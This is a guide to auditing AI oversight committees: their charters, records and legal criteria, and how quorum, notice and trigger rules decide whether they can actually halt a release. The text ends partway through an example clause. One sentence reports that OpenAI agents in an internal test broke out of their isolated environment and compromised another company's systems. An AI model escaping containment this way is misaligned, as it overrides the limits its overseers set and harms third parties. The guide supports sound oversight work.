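# Auditing whether an AI oversight committee can halt high-risk deployments

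## AI oversight committees and how an audit of one works

An AI oversight committee is a board-level or management-level body that an organisation assigns to review its AI systems for risk. AI developers have such committees, as do companies that buy AI and public agencies that use it. Some committees only give advice. Others have, at least on paper, the power to halt a deployment, which means they can decide to stop, delay or withdraw it and management must obey. Deployment means putting an AI system into use, whether for the public, for selected customers or inside the organisation. The power to halt matters most for high-risk deployments, which the organisation's own rules or the law single out for stricter review because of the harm they could do.

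Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI oversight committee really has the power to halt a release. A company may announce that its committee has this power, then release a system without outsiders learning whether the committee examined it, objected to it or knew about it. An audit is one way to find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

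*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes safety committees, escalation and release gates among the things an AI developer's auditors could examine. A release gate is a step in the release process that a system may not pass without a recorded approval.

### Where the committees sit

In a company, a release usually starts with the team that builds the system. That team's managers answer to the chief executive, who answers to the board of directors. A committee's place in this chain of command largely determines whom it can overrule and how much it is told.

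A board committee consists of directors and ranks above the chief executive, so executives who ignore it are defying people who can dismiss them. Its weakness is its access to information. Many directors work part-time and depend on what management tells them (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*).

A management risk committee is made up of executives and senior staff, perhaps the heads of research, security and legal affairs. They hear of trouble early, but they owe their jobs to the chief executive. Schuett and colleagues warn that senior management can disband a body made up of employees, and they doubt that its decisions could ever legally bind the company. But people inside a company seldom comply because of the law. If the chief executive orders that no system ships without the committee's approval, that may be enough to make staff comply, as long as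 the chief executive stands by the order.

Outside advisory boards are not part of the chain, and their history is not encouraging. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it, amid protests over its membership. The council had eight members and planned to meet four times a year. Axon, which makes Taser weapons, lost nine of the eleven members of its AI ethics board in 2022 after it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A company can give an outside body binding powers by contract. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with such powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content. Despite its name, it is not part of Meta's board of directors, so an auditor should not infer a committee's position from its title.

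In a public agency, the chain of authority runs up to an agency head or a minister. The agency's AI governance board is typically a standing group of senior officials from the programme, technology, legal and privacy offices, so it most resembles a management committee. Agencies buy many of their systems, so a deployment may mean buying a system or turning on a new feature in software that staff already use.

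### The basic documents

Most of the paper evidence comes from four kinds of document. The examples below are invented and concern a company preparing to release a model called Heron. "Tier 3" is the company's label for high-risk systems.

| Document | What it is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The document that sets out a committee's duties, powers, members and procedures, also called terms of reference | "No Tier 3 system may go to any user outside the company without the Committee's written approval." |
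| Minutes | The official written record of a meeting's attendance, discussion and decisions | "12 March. Five of seven members present. The Committee questioned the head of research about Heron's cyber tests." |
| Decision record | The entry that states what the committee decided about one system, when, and on what conditions | "Heron, general release. Committee refuses, 12 March, four votes to one. Team may reapply after retesting." |
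| Escalation record | The trail of messages, tickets and reports by which a concern travels up to someone able to act on it | "3 March: tester reports that Heron writes working attack code. 9 March: head of safety emails the committee chair." |

Minutes and decision records overlap, and some organisations keep only the minutes. Decision records are much easier to match against what the company shipped, because each one covers a release rather than a meeting.

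Charters also set procedural rules that can decide a case, such as how many members must attend, what majority they need and who may call a meeting. Schuett and colleagues note that a body that can hold special meetings only at the company's request could not respond properly to an emergency.

### From criteria to finding

*Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), from INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, describes an audit as obtaining and evaluating evidence to determine whether actual conditions conform to established criteria. An audit involves at least three parties: the auditor, the people responsible for the matter under audit, and the users for whom the auditor writes. In an audit of an AI oversight committee, the responsible party is usually management, and the users may be the board, a regulator or the public.

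INTOSAI also distinguishes two kinds of audit. In the first, the responsible party measures itself against the criteria and the auditor tests its statement. In the second, the auditor does the measuring. A company that publishes a claim about its committee and hires a firm to check it is using the first kind, so the company decides which claim the firm checks.

Audit criteria are the rules or promises against which an auditor measures what the organisation did. They can come from laws, public pledges, the charter, or a safety framework, which is an AI developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Such promises are often too loose to test as written. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes one remedy, which is to translate each commitment into specific controls that a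 reviewer can mark as present or absent, then test a random selection of them. In the Heron case, "the Committee approves Tier 3 releases" would become checks on whether somebody assigns a tier to every system, whether enough members attended, and whether the approval is dated before the release.

Then comes the evidence. Homewood and colleagues sort it into four tiers:

- structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, which show how a company means to govern itself;
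- procedural sources, such as approval emails and request tickets;
- operational sources, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a process from start to finish;
- technical sources, such as system logs.

A review limited to the first tier is inexpensive and low-risk for the company, but it gives only limited assurance about what people actually do. This is awkward for an audit of a committee, because the obvious documents to request, the charter and the minutes, both belong to that tier.

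An auditor reaches a finding by comparing the evidence with the criteria. The INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Performance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026) describes this as comparing "what is" with "what should be", and gives a full finding four elements: criteria, condition, cause and effect. Suppose the auditor of the fictional company finds in the server logs that forty customers were already using Heron on 10 March, two days before the committee refused it. The criterion is the charter's rule on written approval. The condition is that forty customers had access without that approval. The cause is a checklist on which the release team counts customer previews as testing. The effect is that outsiders had a model the committee later judged unfit for release. The auditor would have missed this by reading only the charter, the minutes and the decision record, which showed a diligent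 committee firmly refusing the release.

The handbook tells auditors to report favourable findings as well as unfavourable ones. Missing information can itself be a finding, for instance if nobody can establish when a warning reached the committee.

### Who carries out the audit

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check the organisation from within. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) places them in the third line of a common risk management model. Teams in the first line build and run the systems, and risk staff in the second advise and challenge those teams. The third line assesses the work of both and reports to the governing body, usually through its audit committee. According to the paper, most big technology companies had an internal audit team but often neglected the risks that AI poses to society.

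Internal audit is organizationally independent of senior management, but Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, cautions that senior management can capture it. If the committee under audit is a committee of the board, the internal auditors also report to close colleagues of the people they are judging, which is a fair argument for bringing in an outside auditor.

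The auditor is usually a hired firm. Homewood and colleagues compare accounting, consulting, law, security audit, AI audit and AI evaluation firms. The large accounting firms know compliance work well but know very little about the most advanced AI, while the opposite is true of evaluation firms such as METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. The accounting firms' gap seems less serious for an audit of a committee, since most of the questions concern authority, dates and records. But someone on the team still has to be able to tell whether a system that the company labelled low-risk deserved the label. Any hired firm that wants to keep a large client also has a financial reason to be lenient.

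Public auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), have a legal mandate to audit government bodies. US auditors of federal, state and local programmes follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. Its current revision applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines a control as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. A committee's approval step is a control, and an auditor can assess it in two separate ways. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if people followed it as written. Operating effectiveness is whether people followed it, and it worked, over a period.

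The distinction is standard in financial auditing. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing US companies' financial controls, requires auditors to test both the design and the operation of a control. When testing design, the auditor assumes that the people who perform the control have the necessary authority and competence. When testing operation, the auditor has to determine whether they do. The standard concerns errors and fraud in accounts, so it applies to AI releases only by analogy, though the analogy is close.

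Suppose a committee's charter lets it veto high-risk releases, but nobody has asked it to use that power in three years. The design may be sound, but the auditor knows almost nothing about how it works in practice. Perhaps no release in those years deserved a veto. The teams may also have classed every system as low-risk, so that nothing came before the committee, or the chair may have avoided putting a popular product to a vote. In each case, the charter would be the same and the list of vetoes would be empty.

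An auditor needs more than the members' word that they could stop a release. The PCAOB ranks tests of a control, from weakest to strongest, as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance of the control, and holds that inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. It also notes that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. Under its standard, a single deviation does not automatically mean that a control is ineffective. That tolerance makes sense for a check that staff perform thousands of times a year. It is harder to extend to a committee that sees a handful of high-risk releases, because one bypass may be a large share of the cases the committee was meant to catch.

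### Compliance reviews and adequacy reviews

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether an organisation followed its rules, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the rules, and how the organisation carries them out, are good enough for the risk. A committee can easily pass one and fail the other. For example, if a charter requires review only of systems for sale to the public, a company could run its most capable model internally for months without showing it to the committee and still comply fully.

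Public auditors similarly distinguish compliance audits, which check conduct against laws, policies and codes, from performance audits, which assess whether a programme works well and could work better.

Outsiders can judge a company's written rules from published text, but checking whether the company follows them requires access to its internal records. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an example of the first kind of review, scores AI companies' safety frameworks against a set of criteria. Twelve companies had published such frameworks at the time.

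Weak rules also make compliance reviews less informative. Homewood and colleagues point to a clause in Anthropic's 2025 framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. Because the clause permits consultation without requiring it, a reviewer will find the company compliant whether or not it consulted anyone. Readers therefore can't learn much from a clean compliance result unless they have also seen the rules.

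### The questions for the audit

For a committee with a claimed power to halt, the auditor has five questions to answer.

1. Is the power in writing? Some charter, policy or contract has to state that the committee can stop a deployment and that management must comply.
2. Can the members use it? They need the competence to judge a release, and enough security in their posts to vote against the chief executive.
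3. Do risky releases reach them? To answer this the auditor runs a completeness test, which starts from what the organisation deployed and asks whether each item went through the required review. Starting from the committee's own agenda would never have turned up Heron's forty customers.
4. Do warnings reach them? In the fictional case a tester's report took six days to get to the chair, and the customers had access the day after.
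5. Has anyone used the power? If so, the auditor checks whether the deployment really stopped. If not, the auditor needs some other ground for believing that it would.

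## Laws, standards and pledges that supply the audit criteria

A committee's power to halt deployments may come from its charter or from an outside rule that requires the organisation to grant it. Eight such instruments matter most in December 2026: a White House pledge, two state laws, an EU law and its accompanying code, a memo to US federal agencies, and two voluntary frameworks. For each, the auditor needs to know whom it binds and whether it requires an oversight body, a power to halt, records and an outside audit.

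Three of the eight provide for a standing oversight body, but none gives that body the power to stop a release. OpenAI's 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware name a committee that can halt releases, but they bind only OpenAI. At most other organisations, the auditor will have to look for this power in internal documents.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the two-page document morally binding, but that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

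Each company committed itself to "four layers of controls and audits", in the words that webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes from the document:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how they behave, in training and in deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems.
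2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

An auditor can test the fourth layer by checking whether the committee exists and whether the reports reached it. But the Accord does not give the committee any power over releases. The committee is responsible for getting problems fixed, but it would be generous to infer that it can hold back a release until they are, because a company can release a model in March, repair it in May and truthfully tell the committee that it has dealt with the problem.

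The Accord set no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five that the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

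These deadlines are easy to meet on paper. A signed contract with an audit firm satisfies the December deadline, and the firm has no deadline for finishing its work. The auditors may also be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to test. The committee's deadline is the weakest of the five because the company promised only to aim to hold a meeting, so it has arguably kept its word even if it fails to hold one. Even if the meeting takes place, its purpose is to review compliance, so the minutes could be in perfect order even if the committee never considered a release.

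### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

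A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these roughly as risks that a single incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model" or to use it extensively inside the company. The law therefore covers internal use, which many charters omit.

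SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to carry the framework out. A committee would meet this requirement, but so would a single executive with a checklist. The law does not require a company to have an oversight body or to let anyone other than management refuse a release. It also does not require an outside audit, but the company must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and its report on each new frontier model must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

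An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went much further. It would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 is useful to an auditor mainly for the records it creates, which include the published framework, a transparency report for each new frontier model, and reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If a company redacts a published document to protect trade secrets or security, it must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an auditor with access can compare the two versions.

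SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it wrote. It also prohibits the developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promises that a safety committee approves every frontier release, releasing a model without asking the committee may break the law, even though the company adopted that procedure voluntarily.

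#### Whistleblowers under SB 53

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate or correct the problem.

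Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and must share reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them of wrongdoing.

This gives the auditor a dated trail from a worried employee to the board. However, the protection covers a narrow group, so an engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may fall outside it. A quarter is also a long time in a release schedule, so a warning that reaches directors within the legal limit could arrive two months after the model's release.

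#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law closely follows SB 53. Large frontier developers whose models reach New York must publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

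The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments removed that ban, which would have given auditors an external criterion for the release decision itself. Like the amended act, however, the earlier version did not specify who inside the company had to make that decision. The amended act requires neither an oversight committee nor an outside audit.

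### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to organisations that put AI systems or models on the EU market or use AI systems there, wherever the provider is based. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

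The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, were due to apply in August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. An auditor in December 2026 can use these rules to judge how well a company has prepared, but cannot yet report a breach.

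Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This covers a human operator's control over a running system, so a clerk who can switch off a recruitment tool gets no say over whether the company sells it. Other articles require a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and require an organisation using a system to suspend it on finding certain serious risks. These duties fall on the organisation as a whole, and the Act does not require a committee that could enforce them against management.

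Providers of high-risk AI systems must keep their technical documentation for ten years. Most can assess their own compliance, but some biometric systems and regulated products must be assessed by an outside body.

#### The Code of Practice

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for model providers to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

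The chapter is more specific about governance than the Act is. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, and the chapter's model arrangement gives the job to a board committee or another suitable independent body. The signatory must also make someone responsible for assuring the overseeing body that the company's risk processes are adequate, and this assurance may come from inside the company.

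The chapter also contains a stopping rule, which lets a signatory go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to take appropriate measures, which can include withholding, restricting or recalling the model. This rule has limited use as a criterion for auditing a committee because the company defines acceptable risk in its own framework. The chapter also does not require the oversight committee to make the determination, so an executive can declare the risk acceptable without the committee's agreement.

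Of the eight, the Code probably provides the best evidence. Before release, a signatory normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, in which it must explain why it is going ahead and how it reached that decision. An auditor can compare this account with the committee's own decision record. A committee approval that appears in the report but not in the committee's records is an audit finding. The company must keep its safety documentation for at least ten years. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Because those evaluators examine the model, their report will contain little about the committee.

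### US federal agencies

*M-25-21* (2025) is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. It binds most executive agencies but does not cover AI in national security systems. It requires each of the 24 largest agencies to have an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official, with the agency's chief AI officer as vice chair.

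The memo's strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Among other practices, an agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements.

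This is the clearest duty to stop in any of the eight instruments. It is unusually strong because a missing impact assessment is enough to trigger it, even if no one has judged the system dangerous. The auditor can take the agency's list of high-impact uses, look for the required documents, and ask why any system without them is still running.

But the duty belongs to the agency, and the memo does not give the governance board a veto. The chief AI officer can also lawfully waive a required practice in writing, on the ground that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track these waivers and report them to the budget office. The auditor should therefore examine the waiver file as carefully as the approvals, since a system with a waiver may keep running without having met the normal conditions.

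Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The memo requires an independent review inside the agency but not an outside audit, although GAO and the agencies' inspectors general can audit under their own legal powers.

On the day of the Accord, Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order leaves existing documents unchanged and does not alter which technologies federal law covers, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. The memo therefore still applies under its old wording, but newer agency papers may use the new term for the same systems. An auditor who searches an agency's files only for "AI" could miss some of these papers.

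### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

*ISO/IEC 42001* (2023) is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. It binds only organisations that adopt it or promise a customer that they will. Top management must assign and communicate "responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles", but the standard does not require a committee or a power to halt deployments. A company could comply while giving every release decision to the head of product.

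The standard does require documented risk assessments, assessments of each system's impact on people and society, internal audits, and regular reviews by top management. An accredited firm can certify an organisation after an outside audit, then check it yearly. Anthropic obtained such a certificate in January 2025. An auditor should read the certificate's scope, because it may cover only some of the organisation's products. The organisation must also list which of the standard's suggested controls it applies and justify leaving out the rest. An auditor can learn more about release decisions from this list than from the certificate.

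The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and offers no certification. It addresses release decisions more directly than the ISO standard does. It recommends that an organisation decide whether a system's "development or deployment should proceed" and assign responsibility for the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs in unintended ways. When risks are unacceptable, the framework advises safely stopping development and deployment until the organisation can manage those risks.

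NIST's AI Risk Management Framework places responsibility for decisions about AI risk with executive leadership. It recommends that assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, but their role is advisory. An organisation can therefore follow the framework closely without giving anyone the power to overrule the chief executive.

Either framework becomes a proper audit criterion once an organisation commits to it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act encourage large developers to do so, because developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards.

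### Oversight without a power to stop

The table compares the eight instruments. The "Power to halt" column records any power an oversight body has to stop a release, and any duty the organisation itself has to stop.

| Instrument | Whom it binds and status | Oversight body | Power to halt | Records | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies; voluntary, first deadlines 31 December 2026 | Yes, independent board committee | No | Reports to the committee | Yes, by an auditor or evaluator |
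| SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones; in force | No, only "internal governance practices" | No | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers; in force from 1 January 2027 | No | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of AI in the EU; partly in force | No | No, but organisations must withdraw or suspend some systems | Yes | For some high-risk systems |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Signatories; in use | Yes, board committee or other independent body | No, but companies may proceed only if risk is acceptable | Yes, for ten years | Outside tests of models, with exceptions |
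| M-25-21 | Most federal agencies; in force | Yes, governance board at large agencies | No, but agencies must stop non-compliant high-impact uses | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | No | No | Yes | Only for certification |
| NIST framework | Nobody; voluntary guidance | No | No, but it advises stopping when risk is unacceptable | Recommended | No |

The Accord, the Code and M-25-21 all provide for an oversight body but do not give it the power to stop a release. The Code and M-25-21 do contain rules on stopping, but these apply to the organisation rather than to the oversight body. This usually leaves the decision with management, the party that a power to halt is supposed to constrain.

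Under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, a board committee can exercise the board's powers only to the extent that the bylaws or a board resolution provide. So although a board already has authority over the company's executives, its committee may still need an outside rule to guarantee it a veto. A company could create the independent committee that the Accord describes but authorize it only to receive reports, leaving it unable to stop a release except by persuading the full board.

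Compliance with the Code also doesn't show that an oversight committee can halt a deployment, because the required committee may never have had that power. A careful auditor will therefore report compliance and the power to halt as separate findings.

### Whether vague pledges can serve as criteria

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord requires independent assessments without specifying who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The objection is a good one, although Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules for assessors because she runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO certificate.

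The Accord calls for an "independent" committee of the board, but competent auditors could disagree about whether a director is independent if she owns a large block of the company's shares or used to run one of its divisions. They could also disagree about how soon the committee must see a report, and whether a problem counts as fixed when the company has made it less likely or only when it is gone. As a result, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

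ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial audits, requires suitable criteria. One test of suitability is whether different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "The board has designated a committee to receive the auditors' reports" would probably pass this test, but "The committee ensures that issues are remediated" would fail unless someone first defined an issue, a remedy and a time limit.

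The best reply to the objection is that the company's charter and safety framework can supply the detail missing from the pledge. In the Heron example, any two auditors who found the forty customers would agree that the company had broken its charter. The auditor can therefore measure compliance against the charter and use the Accord to explain why the committee exists.

This works only if the company wrote a strict rule, and a company that wants a favourable report has reason to promise little. If its charter provides only that the committee "reviews" major releases, the auditor can't rewrite the promise but can quote it in the report and point out that it gives the committee no power to stop a release.

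Companies can also change their own rules. SB 53 allows a developer to revise its safety framework but requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. No such duty applies to committee charters, many of which are private. The auditor should therefore obtain every version from the period under audit and match each release to the version in force that day. If an amendment removed the requirement for committee approval a week before a difficult launch, the launch would be compliant, but the amendment would be the auditor's most important finding.

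Where a company's public and private rules disagree, the auditor should test compliance with both. For example, if the published framework promises committee approval but the internal charter requires only that the committee be consulted, a release after consultation alone would satisfy the charter but violate the framework. That mismatch is an audit finding and, for a large developer in California, also a legal problem.

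## The power to halt, distinguished from advice, approval and escalation

The auditor has to establish which power a committee holds before testing whether that power works. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard under which the ability to warn, audit, publish a report or recommend a stop does not amount to control.

### Five powers

| Power | What the committee can do | If the committee does nothing | Power to halt? |
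|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion that management may ignore | The release goes ahead | No |
| Escalate | Send the matter to someone senior enough to stop the release | The release goes ahead | No |
| Veto | Stop a release by saying no | The release goes ahead | Yes |
| Approve | Hold back a release until it says yes | The release waits | Yes |
| Withdraw | Order a system out of use after its release | The system stays in use | Yes, but only after release |

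For an unreleased system, the committee's possible powers, from weakest to strongest, are advice, escalation, veto and approval. Each step reduces what management can do without the committee's agreement. Escalation ranks higher if the charter freezes the release until the senior person decides, because the committee can then impose at least a temporary halt.

Withdrawing a deployed system binds management as firmly as refusing to approve it, but it comes later, when the system may already have done harm. It also can't recall copies of a model that outsiders have downloaded. A committee needs the power to withdraw systems as well as approval or veto, because some dangers surface only after launch. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions stop dangerous technology, found that no leading AI developer's safety framework provides for halting a model already running.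 This finding may be slightly too harsh, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* noted that Anthropic's 2025 framework mentioned withdrawal as a last resort.

Companies use words such as "sign-off" and "clearance" loosely. To find out what a company means by them, the auditor can ask what would have happened to a particular release if the committee had never replied. If the release would have gone out on schedule, the committee did not have the power of approval.

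### Silence, ties and missing members

Veto and approval produce the same result when every member attends and the vote is clear, but opposite results when the committee fails to reach a decision. Suppose a committee has seven members, needs five present for a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote), and needs four votes to decide anything. If only four members attend, or six attend and split evenly, the committee can't decide. The deployment then goes ahead unless it required the committee's approval.

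| What happens | If the committee must approve | If the committee may veto |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody calls a meeting | Release waits | Release goes ahead |
| Four attend and all oppose the release | Release waits | Release goes ahead |
| Six attend and split three to three | Release waits | Release goes ahead |
| Five attend, three oppose and two support | Release waits | Release goes ahead |
| Seven attend and four oppose | Release stops | Release stops |
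| Seven attend and four support | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead |

In the second row, all four members present oppose the release, but they are too few to hold a valid vote, so under a veto arrangement the release still goes ahead. Three members who side with management could arrange this by not attending.

How a charter defines a majority can also change the result. Schuett and colleagues note that it may mean a majority of all members or only of those present. In the fourth row, three opponents among the five members present would be enough for a veto if only those present are counted, but not if all members are.

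Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or voting threshold can bias a committee towards inaction. The effect on releases depends on the committee's power. Inaction keeps a system in the laboratory if the committee must approve its release, but lets it go to market if the committee has only a veto.

Requiring approval can also cause unwanted delays. Three absent members can hold up a release that the other four want, and a committee that meets once a quarter could delay an urgent security fix. Companies can address this by not requiring approval for changes that only reduce risk. Approval is the better default for high-risk releases because an unnecessary delay is usually easier to repair than an unnecessary launch.

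### Testing the charter clause by clause

The charter has to say "the Committee decides" rather than "management decides after consulting the Committee". Perez asks who may stop what, under what conditions and "against whose objection". The last question matters most here, because a committee that needs the chief executive's consent to stop a release adds nothing to what the chief executive could already do. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person behind every decision, since a committee can obscure who is responsible. A charter can partly address this by requiring a record of how each member voted.

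The charter also has to define deployment, and the definition should cover more than public launches. According to Perez, Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. The public received Claude Fable 5, which passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers received Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. A charter limited to public releases would have sent Fable 5 to the committee but not Mythos 5, which was less guarded.

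The definition of deployment should also cover internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test broke out of their isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Updates need a rule too. Otherwise, a team could get approval for a cautious version of a system and then give it web access a month later.

For purchased systems, *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that the developer has the stronger claim to decide whether to release a model, and the customer to decide what the model does inside its own business. A hospital's committee can't stop a developer from selling a diagnostic model, but it can stop the hospital from using it on patients. Its charter should therefore cover new uses of a system as well as purchases and new features.

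Next, the auditor examines the triggers that send a system to the committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that an organisation can write these so that no system ever meets them. A simple check is to apply them to the past year's deployments. If none qualifies, the committee may never be able to use its veto. The charter should also let the committee call in a system that met none of the triggers.

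A committee that can halt only systems that reach the risk thresholds in the company's safety framework can't halt a system over a danger that the framework failed to foresee. This gap is serious because nine of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. OpenAI's committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

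If management must give the committee 24 hours' notice of a release but the committee needs 48 hours to convene, the release can go out before anyone votes. This defeats a veto but not a power of approval, because a release that needs approval must wait for the vote. Schuett and colleagues report that Meta's Oversight Board requires eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and two days' notice for remote ones, with an exception to the two-day rule for imminent emergencies. A charter for release decisions needs a notice period closer to two days, plus a way to act before the meeting. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single project to build highly capable AI, includes an emergency pause that both technical staff and leaders could trigger.

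The charter should also state who can override a halt. If the chief executive can, the committee is only advising. An override by the full board of directors is easier to defend, particularly if overriding is difficult and visible. Schuett and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule for an outside ethics board, that the company's directors could override a decision only by matching the majority that adopted it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish who holds each power, who can override it, and which body must be told of the override.

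Drafters can easily forget to include rules for lifting a halt. Perez found binding stop requirements in only seven of forty AI governance instruments, and no complete account in any of them of when operation may resume. The charter will usually have to supply that rule. If management may declare the problem solved, it can end a halt whenever it wants, so it is better to require evidence and a new decision by the committee. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would require an affirmative safety case (a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) before work moves to its next stage.

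Finally, the auditor should trace the power up through the documents that grant it, such as a chief executive's order, a board resolution or the bylaws, until reaching one that management can't change alone. If there is none, the committee holds its power only for as long as management allows.

### A weak clause and its repair

Suppose the charter of the company that built Heron had contained this clause instead:

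> The Committee may recommend delay of a high-risk release; management shall give due regard to its recommendation.

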